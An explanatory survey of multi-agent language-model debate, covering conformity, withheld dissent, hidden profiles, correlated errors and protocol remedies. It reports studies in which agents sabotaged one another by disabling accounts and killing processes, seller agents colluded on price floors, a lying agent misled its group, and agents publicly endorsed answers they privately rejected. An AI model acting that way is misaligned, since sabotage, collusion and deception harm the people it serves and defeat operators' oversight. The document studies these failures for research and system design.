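# Rules, transparency and identity systems for interactions between AI agents

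## How AI agents interact, and what distortion means

An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts or answers to complete a task. Developers increasingly run agents in groups. Some groups split a job into parts, some check one another's work, some argue over a question until they agree on an answer, and some trade. In most of these groups, as with juries and committees, developers hope that several members will catch what one would miss.

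Agents often copy one another, leave out facts, keep quiet about disagreement or believe lies. Distortion is any way in which interaction leaves a group's conclusion less faithful to its members' combined evidence than it could have been. If a group gets a question wrong because no member had the relevant fact, that is ignorance rather than distortion.

### A debate, round by round

Most of the research concerns multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that many later experiments follow. The paper illustrates it with the problem of finding the total number of gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds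 as rubies.

Two copies of the same model first answer a math problem separately. One makes an algebra mistake and gets 225. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly gets 595 gems. The program that runs the debate then pastes each agent's answer and reasoning into the other's prompt and asks for an updated response. The agent that had 225 now accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and gets 560, while the other stays at 595. After one more exchange, both give 595. If they had still disagreed, a decision rule, usually majority vote, would have produced a single result from their final answers.

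*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure in general form. Each of N agents first answers from the question alone. In each of the T rounds that follow, every agent receives the question and the previous answers of the agents it can see, then answers again. After the last round, a decision rule takes the N final answers and returns one. If T is zero, the procedure is an ordinary vote. Many of the rules against distortion change one part of this procedure: who sees whose answers (the topology), whether the answers carry names, what the prompt asks for, or how the decision rule works.

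In the treasure-chest transcript, the agent that first answered 225 shows no arithmetic in its last message. It only says it agrees with the other agent and repeats that agent's number. It may have checked the sum or simply given in, and the transcript doesn't show which. The same uncertainty applies to much of the evidence on debate.

### One owner or several

In that example, one research team controlled both agents and wanted only a correct total from them. An operator in this position can read every message, replace any agent and impose any rule. The same is true with more agents. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents shared a forum while they searched for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

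Agents with different owners can have conflicting goals. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may both be seeking a deal, but at different prices, and neither owner can look inside the other's system. Anthropic also staged a small conflict of goals by instructing three copies of one model each to move the same program to a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about one another. Nobody had told them to be hostile, but with every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that they were being deliberately obstructed and turned to sabotage, disabling accounts and killing one another's processes. Runs with the Mythos 5 model ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

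So a rule that makes sense in one setting can be useless in the other. For example, "tell the group everything you know" is good advice for a team of diagnosticians but bad advice for a negotiator.

### The vote that every rule has to beat

Suppose five agents each answer a yes-or-no question once, without any contact, and the majority answer wins. A discussion rule meant to improve accuracy is worth having only if it beats this vote, because the vote uses the same agents and needs only five answers, while a discussion with two rounds of revision needs fifteen.

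The vote is also more accurate than it looks, for a reason the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The majority's chance of being right then grows with the (odd) size of the group and approaches certainty. If each of five voters is right with probability p, the probability that three, four or five of them are right, and so the majority is right, is 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

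| Correct votes out of five | Each agent right 70% of the time | Each agent right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Four | 36.0% | 7.7% |
| Five | 16.8% | 1.0% |
| Correct majority | 83.7% | 31.7% |

When each agent is right 70% of the time, the group's vote is almost 14 points more accurate than any one member, even though the agents don't communicate. When each is right 40% of the time, the vote is more than eight points less accurate, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If four of the five 70% agents always copy the fifth, the group's accuracy stays at 70%, because the five votes carry only as much information as one.

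(The one-half threshold belongs to questions with two options. With more options, Choi and colleagues prove, a large enough group will still tend to pick the right answer even if each agent chooses it well under half the time, provided it remains the likeliest single choice.)

The premise to worry about is that the agents' votes are independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, voters who do not influence one another can still cast statistically dependent votes, because shared evidence and shared ways of thinking push them in the same direction. This clearly applies to language models, whose training data overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100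 human annotators. The average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), the nine models were worth about 2.2. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

The best of the nine judges scored 71.8% on its own, and on another set of sentence pairs the best judge scored 84.2% and the panel 77.7%. This is why the other baseline is a single strong agent working alone, which is hard to beat. In a typical result, from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right. The baseline is even harder to beat when the single agent gets as much computation as the group. In *Single-Agent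 LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a single agent with the same budget of reasoning text matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent system, including debate, except where the single agent had trouble using all the material it was given.

Voting also has a hard limit. A procedure that picks one of its members' answers must fail whenever all of them are wrong, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. Across 67 models, that happened on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though this figure rests on only 17 problems. Discussion may get around this limit, because agents that exchange reasons can reach an answer that none of them gave at first. Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one. Groups could also improve without producing new answers. In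 the Colombian law benchmark, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote failed to select many of those right answers.

A single agent is a fair comparison only when someone could give it the whole problem, and nobody can do that when the agents' owners keep their information private from each other.

### When no vote can work

Suppose three agents must choose between job candidates A and B. All three have read that B has managed a team, speaks the clients' language and can start on Monday, and that A has a relevant degree. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, and all three of these facts favour A: one agent has seen A's excellent work samples, another knows that A wrote the software the firm runs on, and the third has a glowing reference for A. If every fact counts as one point, each agent sees three points for B and two for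 A, and picks B. They unanimously choose the wrong candidate, because A leads by four to three when all the facts are counted.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group task in which the shared facts favour a wrong option and members can identify the right one only by pooling their private information. In Condorcet's terms, the shared facts are a common cause that misleads every voter, so adding voters of the same kind does not help and only communication can.

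The task helps researchers distinguish a failure of the group from a failure of its members. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks in which agents are not told that their information differs. The benchmark includes a machine-generated task only if agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with every fact, and at most 20% of the time with only their own share, before discussion. Of 200 candidates, 57 passed. A group's failure on such a task is therefore hard to attribute to the difficulty of the puzzle. Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7% correct, while groups averaged 30.1% after discussion.

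### Four distortions

Conformity means switching to an answer because other agents hold it, not because of the reasons they give. For example, an agent calculates 595, sees four peers at 560, finds no mistake in its own sum and switches anyway. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran debates among groups of three small models and compared the majority answer before and after two rounds. Every group got worse on a test of common-sense questions. One mixed group fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on a general-knowledge test, although some groups improved on school mathematics. These models are weak by current standards. A fall in accuracy also does not by itself prove conformity, since bad arguments can persuade agents too. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, test for conformity more directly by asking each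 agent for its answer twice, once in front of the group and once in private, with a promise that no one will see the answer. If the two answers differ and the public one matches the majority, the agent is withholding its disagreement.

The hiring group loses a fact if the agent with the reference never mentions it, or mentions it once and no other agent takes it up. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the facts needed to understand an ethical question or a news story and found that discussion erased up to 72% of them, while the agents' positions converged. An operator who saw only the growing agreement would have thought the discussion was going well.

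Agents that learned the same misconception will give the same wrong answer even if they never interact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so switching to better models may make this problem worse. When agents with the same misconception interact, their agreement looks like confirmation. The theoretical analysis in *Multi-LLM Debate* shows that debate among similar models can converge on the majority opinion, and that when this opinion is a common misconception, the debate is likely to end with it.

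Agents can work against their own group through deception, or together against outsiders through collusion. To study deception, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave five agents partial views of an object being moved. Their combined observations were enough to determine where it ended up. When all five were honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one key witness lied, the figure for the other four fell to 14.2%. The false story kept spreading through honest agents after the liar had left. In a test of collusion, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

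Real failures mix several of these. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors in 3,211 failed debates and compared them with 500 successful ones. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and faulty reasoning was as common in them as in the failures. The difference was whether the group recovered. A wrong framing of the problem persisted in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who designs rules, because the rules don't have to prevent every mistake as long as they keep mistakes open to correction.

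### Three families of remedy

Interaction rules set who speaks when, who hears whom, whether answers are attributed, and how the group draws out disagreement and makes decisions. They are well suited to countering conformity and the loss of facts. In the hiring case, requiring each agent to list its facts before naming a candidate would address the problem directly. Such rules help much less when the agents share an error, because no agent has a doubt for the rules to draw out.

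Transparency mechanisms determine what the system records and who can read it. A log of every message lets an auditor find where the reference dropped out, or notice that two sellers have settled on a price floor. Identity systems establish which agent is speaking, who answers for it and how it has behaved before. One component is the verifiable credential, a digitally signed statement about an agent that others can check without contacting the issuer. Sanctions, meaning penalties or lost rights for breaking a rule, usually depend on both kinds of system, because an enforcer needs evidence of the breach and someone to hold accountable.

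Some of what looks like bad group procedure may be a lack of information. When Pitre and colleagues changed one feature of their systems at a time, explicit roles had no detectable effect, and neither a hierarchy nor a larger team significantly reduced failures overall. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Designers also can't just tell agents to be more suspicious. Anthropic argues that an agent that discounts what others report will resist the lying witness but also dismiss the one colleague who holds the decisive fact about candidate A. A more trusting agent will listen to the colleague but also believe the liar. Human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. For example, a court discounts testimony from an interested party but still protects a lone witness. Anthropic writes that agents that meet in a market today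 have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

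## When discussion beats a vote, and how silence about disagreement spoils it

If three of five agents start with the wrong answer, a majority vote will return it. Discussion gives the other two a chance to change the result, but only if they say that they disagree. In September 2026, Mansuri and colleagues published a theory of how much silence about disagreement a group can tolerate.

### How a right minority grows or dies out

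In the theory, a group chooses between a right and a wrong answer over several rounds. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement. In each round an agent looks at what q other agents said last time. If most of them agree with its belief, it states that belief. If most of them disagree, it does one of two things:

- With probability c, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer instead of its own. It then adopts that answer as its private belief with probability a, the internalization rate.
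- With probability 1 − c, it states its own belief. It may also reconsider. The chance of this is ρ times the share of visible statements that contradict it, and an agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r.

Agents on the majority side also reconsider when they see a dissenting statement, which is how a wrong majority can lose members.

Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 agents are right, and that a = 0.5, ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and c = 0.3. Nearly everyone the 20 can see is wrong. Six of them keep quiet, and three of those come to believe the wrong answer. The other 14 speak up and reconsider, and a fifth of them, 2.8 on average, switch to the wrong answer. But about q agents see each of the 14 statements, and each of those agents reconsiders with probability 1/q, so each statement prompts about one reconsideration. 80% of these lead to the right answer, which adds 11.2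 agents. The minority grows from 20 to 25.4, a factor of 1.27.

If c rises to 0.7, 14 of the 20 keep quiet, and seven of those give up the right answer. The six who speak lose 1.2 and win over 4.8 others. The number holding the right answer falls to 16.6, which is 0.83 times what it was, and over further rounds the right answer disappears.

The general formula comes from the same bookkeeping. Out of every right agent, c(1 − a) stays silent and keeps its belief, (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) speaks and keeps its belief, and the speakers win over another (1 − c)ρr. Let γ = ρ(2r − 1). This is the net correction rate, meaning the rate at which reconsideration leads agents to the right answer minus the rate at which it leads them away. The three terms then add up to a growth factor of

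1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The right minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when c is below the critical withholding rate

c* = γ/(γ + a).

In the example γ is 0.6, so c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. (The formula ignores a delay, since agents respond to the previous round's statements. With the delay, the minority settles into growing by about 18% a round instead of 27%, or shrinking by 13% instead of 17%. The critical rate stays the same.)

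If a is zero, c* is 1, so silence does no lasting damage as long as the silent agents keep their beliefs. If reconsidering agents do no better than a coin toss, γ is zero or less, and no amount of openness will correct the group. The threshold also applies only if each agent sees at least three others, because an agent that sees only one treats that agent's statement as the majority. Above c*, the outcome depends on the group's initial answers. A group that starts with a large enough majority for the right answer still ends up right, so silence mainly hurts groups that start with the wrong answer.

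### Measuring silence

In the main test, a hidden profile, five copies of a language model choose between two job candidates. The better candidate is the one with more positive findings. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent also holds two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. If five such agents pooled everything, the stronger candidate would win by 11 to eight. Each agent can publish one of its findings per round, for three rounds.

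Mansuri and colleagues calculated the rates from the logs by comparing each agent's public statements with private answers collected in a separate query every round. They counted an opportunity to dissent whenever an agent's previous private answer opposed the visible majority. If the agent then publicly stated the majority's answer, they counted withholding. If its new private answer had also moved to the majority, they counted internalization as well. They based the net correction rate on how often agents facing disagreement moved from wrong to right, compared with how often they moved from right to wrong.

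This method defines withholding more broadly than usual, because it also counts an agent that reads a new fact, honestly changes its mind and says so. In models that reason at length before answering, the published evidence and the agent's own new private answer both favoured the majority in most of the "withheld" rounds. That looks more like persuasion by misleading evidence than like silence. The measured value of a also depends on how the researchers ask. When they requested the public and private answers in one reply, the private answer had often not changed yet, so the same rounds no longer counted as internalization.

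### Telling agents to speak honestly

The researchers compared three versions of the agents' instructions. The first told agents to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, because a "lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The second added nothing. The third told agents that the team valued agreement, that publicly contradicting the group was damaging, and that they would be evaluated on team cohesion as well as correctness.

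Agents withheld more under the cohesive instruction than under the honest one, and the gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose further above c*. The same pattern held on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses. It was unclear on a set of questions that require facts from several documents, where groups gained from discussion even though the estimated c* was zero. The theory generally underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong start, because it leaves out the most obvious way to recover, which is for an agent to publish a fact that changes the count.

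The task affected how much agents withheld about as much as the instruction did. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option and gives its holder a clear reason to object, and most on the diagnoses, where most private clues were neutral.

Friendliness between agents can make their group's answers less accurate, even without an explicit demand for agreement. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents who learned that all their relationships with one another were positive reached a less accurate majority vote than agents who learned nothing about relationships in 10 of 12 comparisons on factual questions. However, groups of open-weight models did worse with all-negative relationships than with all-positive ones.

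The honest instruction did not bring any of the reasoning models below their critical rate, c*. They withheld less than the other models, but their internalization was so high that c* was very low. Switching reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, raised the gain from discussion in all six models tested. Net correction rose and internalization fell or stayed the same, but withholding did not change consistently. Mansuri and colleagues also found that reasoning models tended to publish the findings that supported their own choice. The much weaker gpt-4o-mini published decisive evidence more often and used it less well, but still gained more from discussion.

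These comparisons can't show that silence itself causes the loss, because an instruction may change many things at once. So the researchers fixed c directly. In one condition, software replaced every agent's public answer with its private one, which makes c zero. In another, it replaced the public answer with the visible majority's answer, which makes c one. Forcing agents to follow the majority nearly eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them to share their private answers raised the gain only for gpt-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private.

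This is the paper's most useful result for someone running a group of agents. An honesty instruction is only one sentence long and seems worth including, but it addresses a specific problem, which is that agents' public answers differ from their private ones. The operator can check for this first by asking agents privately. If the answers already match, the group needs something else, probably better sharing of facts.

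### Hidden profiles, with agents and with people

Anthropic reported a similar weakness in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 runs per model. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time. For the other models the figure was between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from a single coin toss. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%.

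Human groups fail in the same way. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985. According to a summary of later research by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, people are more likely to mention and repeat facts that several members already know, so discussion tends to reinforce the preferences they came with. Li and colleagues ran three of their HiddenBench tasks with both people and GPT-4.1 agents, so the two can be compared directly.

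| Group | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion closed just over half of the gap for people but less than a third for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 did better than people on the tasks when it had all the facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best of the 15 models on the full benchmark, closed about 59%.

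The agents could reason about the information but failed to share it. When Li and colleagues had every agent disclose all its information in the first round, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash groups. Instructions alone helped less. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 groups reached 36.7% when told that their information differed and 46.7% when told to share everything. Longer discussions didn't help, with accuracy at 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups did worse, with 51.4% for three agents and 2.3% for seven, though on different tasks.

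It is less clear whether better models will solve this. Anthropic found that more intelligent models performed better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its individual accuracy reliably predicted how well its groups did. Mansuri and colleagues found that a weak older model gained more from discussion than several newer ones. Mythos 5 did much better than every other model in Anthropic's test, so capability may matter a great deal past some point. But that is one model from one developer, and even its groups scored about 15 points below a single agent with all the facts.

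### How much of this is conformity?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a volunteer among people who were secretly working for him and asked everyone which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but on some rounds the others all named the same wrong line. Volunteers went along with them about a third of the time. They conformed far less often when they could write their answers privately, or when just one other person gave the right answer.

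Researchers have copied this design with language models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a small Llama model became much less accurate when its peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, but hardly changed when they disagreed among themselves. Two papers from 2026 give reasons to be careful about attributing this to the pressure that Asch's volunteers felt.

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) point out that an Asch-style prompt both introduces other speakers and repeats a wrong answer. They asked six small open models a question, inserted some text, and asked again. The wrong answer they inserted was the one each model had ranked most plausible after the right one.

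| Text inserted before the second answer | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Statements naming an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same, from six named peers in a chatty style | 66.8% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

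Most of the effect remained when there was nobody to conform to. Presenting the claim as a retrieved reference was about as persuasive as attributing it to the expert panel. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated claim as evidence for it, even though repetition adds no information. If they are right, hiding the speakers' names can remove only part of the effect. However, these models have at most nine billion parameters, and they saw bare assertions instead of arguments. Conformity could account for a quite different share of the effect in a real discussion among stronger agents.

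*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents change their answers without peer influence. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions, and the analysis covers the 1,040 on which they disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any peer's answer, agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw what their peers had chosen. The paper counts only these switches as conformity, and they were not mostly harmful: 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

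How often models change their answers without peers varies with the wording of the request and the model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. On the exam questions, the share of answers that changed without peers ranged from 12% for one model to 74% for another. A study that reports only how many agents changed their minds in a debate is therefore weak evidence about peer pressure.

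Letting the agents read one another's full reasoning made the group's vote no more accurate than private reconsideration did. The vote was right on 77.35% of all the questions in both cases, but reading the reasoning used 57% more text. Compared with private reconsideration, it corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong.

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent conformity. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and intervened on the top fifth to promote independence. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. This is a serious problem for any rule that agents should simply stick to their views, because it protects wrong answers as well as right ones, and an agent can't know in advance whether its answer is right.

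Repetition and instability don't fully explain why models conform. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when their votes were public. Making a vote public doesn't change how good the peers' answers are as evidence, so this difference looks like social pressure, or at least a learned imitation of it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which most agents publicly support a position they privately disagree with. Across eight models and 100 scenarios, between 64% and 94% of agents conformed. A secret ballot in such a group could produce the opposite result.

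*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) examines when agents change their minds during a debate. Three small models debated, and each agent had to answer right after reading its peers' messages, before it could write any reasoning. Among agents of one model that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. So an agent may often change its mind before it writes its explanation for the change. A peer's reasoning had more influence than its answer alone, so the agents were not necessarily just copying. But debate improved accuracy only slightly over the initial vote, and it raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points over solitary reflection.

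These disputes affect what an operator should measure. To attribute a change in an agent's answer to conformity, the operator needs at least a control in which agents reconsider alone, a control that repeats the claim without attributing it to a speaker, and a private answer from each agent as well as its public one. Each of the papers above has some of these controls, but none uses all of them in a realistic discussion.

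### What yielding agents still represent

An agent's private answer might be no closer to what the model "thinks" than its public one. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) therefore looks inside the model. It uses questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted peers then insist on a wrong answer, such as Rome.

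The researchers read the model's internal activity as it began its second answer, using a technique that estimates which words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original middle step ranked among the top 100 words and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity, so a score of zero means no trace of the original step beyond chance. Among agents that gave in, the score was 0.85 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.24 for a small Gemma model, 0.22 for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 0.03 for a Llama model. The Llama agents also gave in most often, on 90% of the questions, compared with 8% for Qwen3.5-4B.

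So at least some agents still compute the premise of the right answer while they state the wrong one. This doesn't show that they believe the right answer, because the premise can come straight from the question, and it was still present when the agent had never given an answer of its own. A low score doesn't prove sincere persuasion either. When a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer, the score dropped almost to zero in three of the four models.

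Ni and Zou also tried strengthening the middle step artificially. At the best setting, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated entity. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in the other two models. In the first round of free debates, a vote based on the agents' internal states was no more accurate than a vote based on what they said.

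In a side result, hiding an agent's own earlier answer from it raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%, but lowered Llama's share from 90% to 71%. It is therefore worth testing, for each model, whether to let agents see their earlier answers.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

If agents agree too easily, a designer could do what human organisations have long done and appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Keith Brown and John Rogers, found that groups produced more and better ideas when a dissenter really held the minority view than when someone played the role. One likely reason, noted in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), is that people assigned the role can struggle to argue for points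 they don't believe, and so raise superficial objections. Sincere disagreement also helps with hidden profiles. In experiments by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), groups solved these problems more often when their members started out with different preferences, even if nobody had initially preferred the right option.

Researchers have tested assigned dissent in AI groups, with results that depend heavily on the model. Li and colleagues instructed between none and all of the agents in groups of four to take an adversarial stance:

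- One dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, but with two dissenters it fell back to 34.2%.
- GPT-5-mini groups never found the right answer without a dissenter, and reached 36.1% with two or three.
- GPT-4.1-mini did best, at 58.3%, when all four agents were adversarial.
- Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with a single dissenter.

The results suggest that a dissenter helps a group that agrees too early and disrupts one that was already sharing its facts. But these runs seem to use only three tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash groups without dissenters scored just 17.3% on the larger set of 18. The results rule out a devil's advocate as a safe default, but they don't show which models should have one.

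Assigned dissenters may also fail to dissent. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), which studies agents that debate and draft constitutions, warns that agents with adversarial roles can silently give in to the consensus, and cites a supposedly hostile "Hegemon" that agreed with the other agents during the debate. An operator who relies on a dissenter needs to check the transcript for objections. A high rate of agreement is itself a reason for suspicion. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the starting answers of the members of 100 human groups. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had, and their consensus did not track accuracy.

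A more promising approach is to find an agent that already disagrees. In Babu and colleagues' system, each agent regularly reports how likely it considers each option. If the group becomes confident while little new evidence is appearing, a controller can ask the agent whose estimates differ most from the group's average to challenge the leading answer. The system beat fixed speaking schedules and unstructured discussion on hidden-profile tasks across 12 models. It also changes who speaks and asks for missing facts, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to choosing a sincere dissenter.

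Even a sincere dissenter who is right may need an ally to persuade others. Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. GPT-4o was right 5.6% of the time when none of its peers were, 14.0% when one was, and 61.2% when two were. The increase from one to two was larger than the increase from two to three. Asch's volunteers needed only one ally to resist a majority, but they could see the right answer for themselves. No one seems to have run an AI version of Nemeth's experiment yet, with sincere and assigned dissenters making the same case to the same group.

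## Independent first answers, speaking order and who hears whom

An operator can control when agents first see one another's answers, whether they speak in turn, and whose messages they receive. Software can enforce these rules however the agents tend to behave, whereas telling agents to be honest, or appointing one of them to object, works only if the model responds well to the instruction.

### Answering before listening

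In many systems, one agent writes a draft and the others respond to it. If the draft is wrong, an agent that would have solved the problem alone may refine the wrong answer instead. To prevent this, the program can have every agent answer from the question alone and release the answers only once all are in. Du and colleagues' debates start this way, but discussions in which agents take turns often don't.

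Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues measured the rule's effect in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025). Three copies of a small Llama model, each with a different expert persona, discussed questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers also measured how similar the agents' final answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Similarity of answers |
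|---|---|---|
| One agent drafts, the others respond | 58.3% | 0.888 |
| Every agent drafts alone, then they discuss | 62.8% | 0.870 |
| Every agent drafts alone, then sees only the previous round's answers | 65.7% | 0.845 |
| One agent drafts, the others respond critically | 59.4% | 0.843 |
| Agents share their reasoning but not their answers | 51.9% | 0.916 |

(The paper puts the gain from independent drafts at 3.3 points, but its averages differ by 4.5, which is also the figure in the underlying thesis, Kaesberg (2024), *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*.)

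Agents told to be critical gave answers as varied as those in the best procedure, but they were hardly more accurate than the ordinary group. Variety therefore seems to help much more when it comes from separate attempts at the question than when it comes from instructions in a prompt. Answers became more alike when agents shared their reasoning but not their answers, even though this might be expected to prevent copying. The group was also less accurate than a single agent reasoning step by step, which scored 55.5%.

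The experiment lacks the most important comparison, a plain vote on the independent drafts. In related tests by Kaesberg and colleagues, accuracy drifted down when agents discussed for more rounds before voting, and up when more agents took part. This suggests that much of the gain came from the separate attempts and little from the discussion. The gain may also be smaller for better models. With a Llama model almost nine times as large, discussion beat a single agent reasoning step by step on only a few of the tests.

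Independent first answers don't solve a hidden profile. In the hiring example, all three agents would still start with candidate B.

### Taking turns or answering together

An agent that has committed to an answer may also be reluctant to give it up. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compared simultaneous and sequential discussion on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was at fault. The researchers chose the posts on which readers disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated the posts in pairs for up to four rounds, choosing among five verdicts.

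In the simultaneous version, each model gave a verdict and an explanation without seeing the other's. If they disagreed, each received the other's response and answered again. The table gives the share of all 1,000 dilemmas in which a model changed its first verdict.

| Model | Against GPT-4.1 | Against Claude | Against Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | – | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2% | – | 34.1% |
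| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.2% | 33.3% | – |

These percentages understate the contrast, because they include the dilemmas on which a pair agreed from the start. GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed on 464 dilemmas. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in six of them, and Gemini in 412.

In the sequential, or round-robin, version, the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own. When GPT-4.1 spoke after Claude, the two agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66.1% when they answered separately. GPT-4.1 almost never abandoned a verdict it had already given, but it readily adopted Claude's when it had not yet given one. When Claude spoke second, the two agreed in the first round only 40% of the time, less often than when they answered separately, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict may have made Claude more likely to disagree.

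Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated these tendencies with a statistical model. If one earlier speaker in the same round had chosen a verdict, the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it rose by a factor of 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or practically nothing, for Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2 held on to its own verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 did, but an earlier speaker's choice roughly halved its odds of choosing the same. An operator who tests a model for conformity under one protocol therefore can't assume that the result holds under another. (All of these models are now old, and none of them reasoned at length before answering.)

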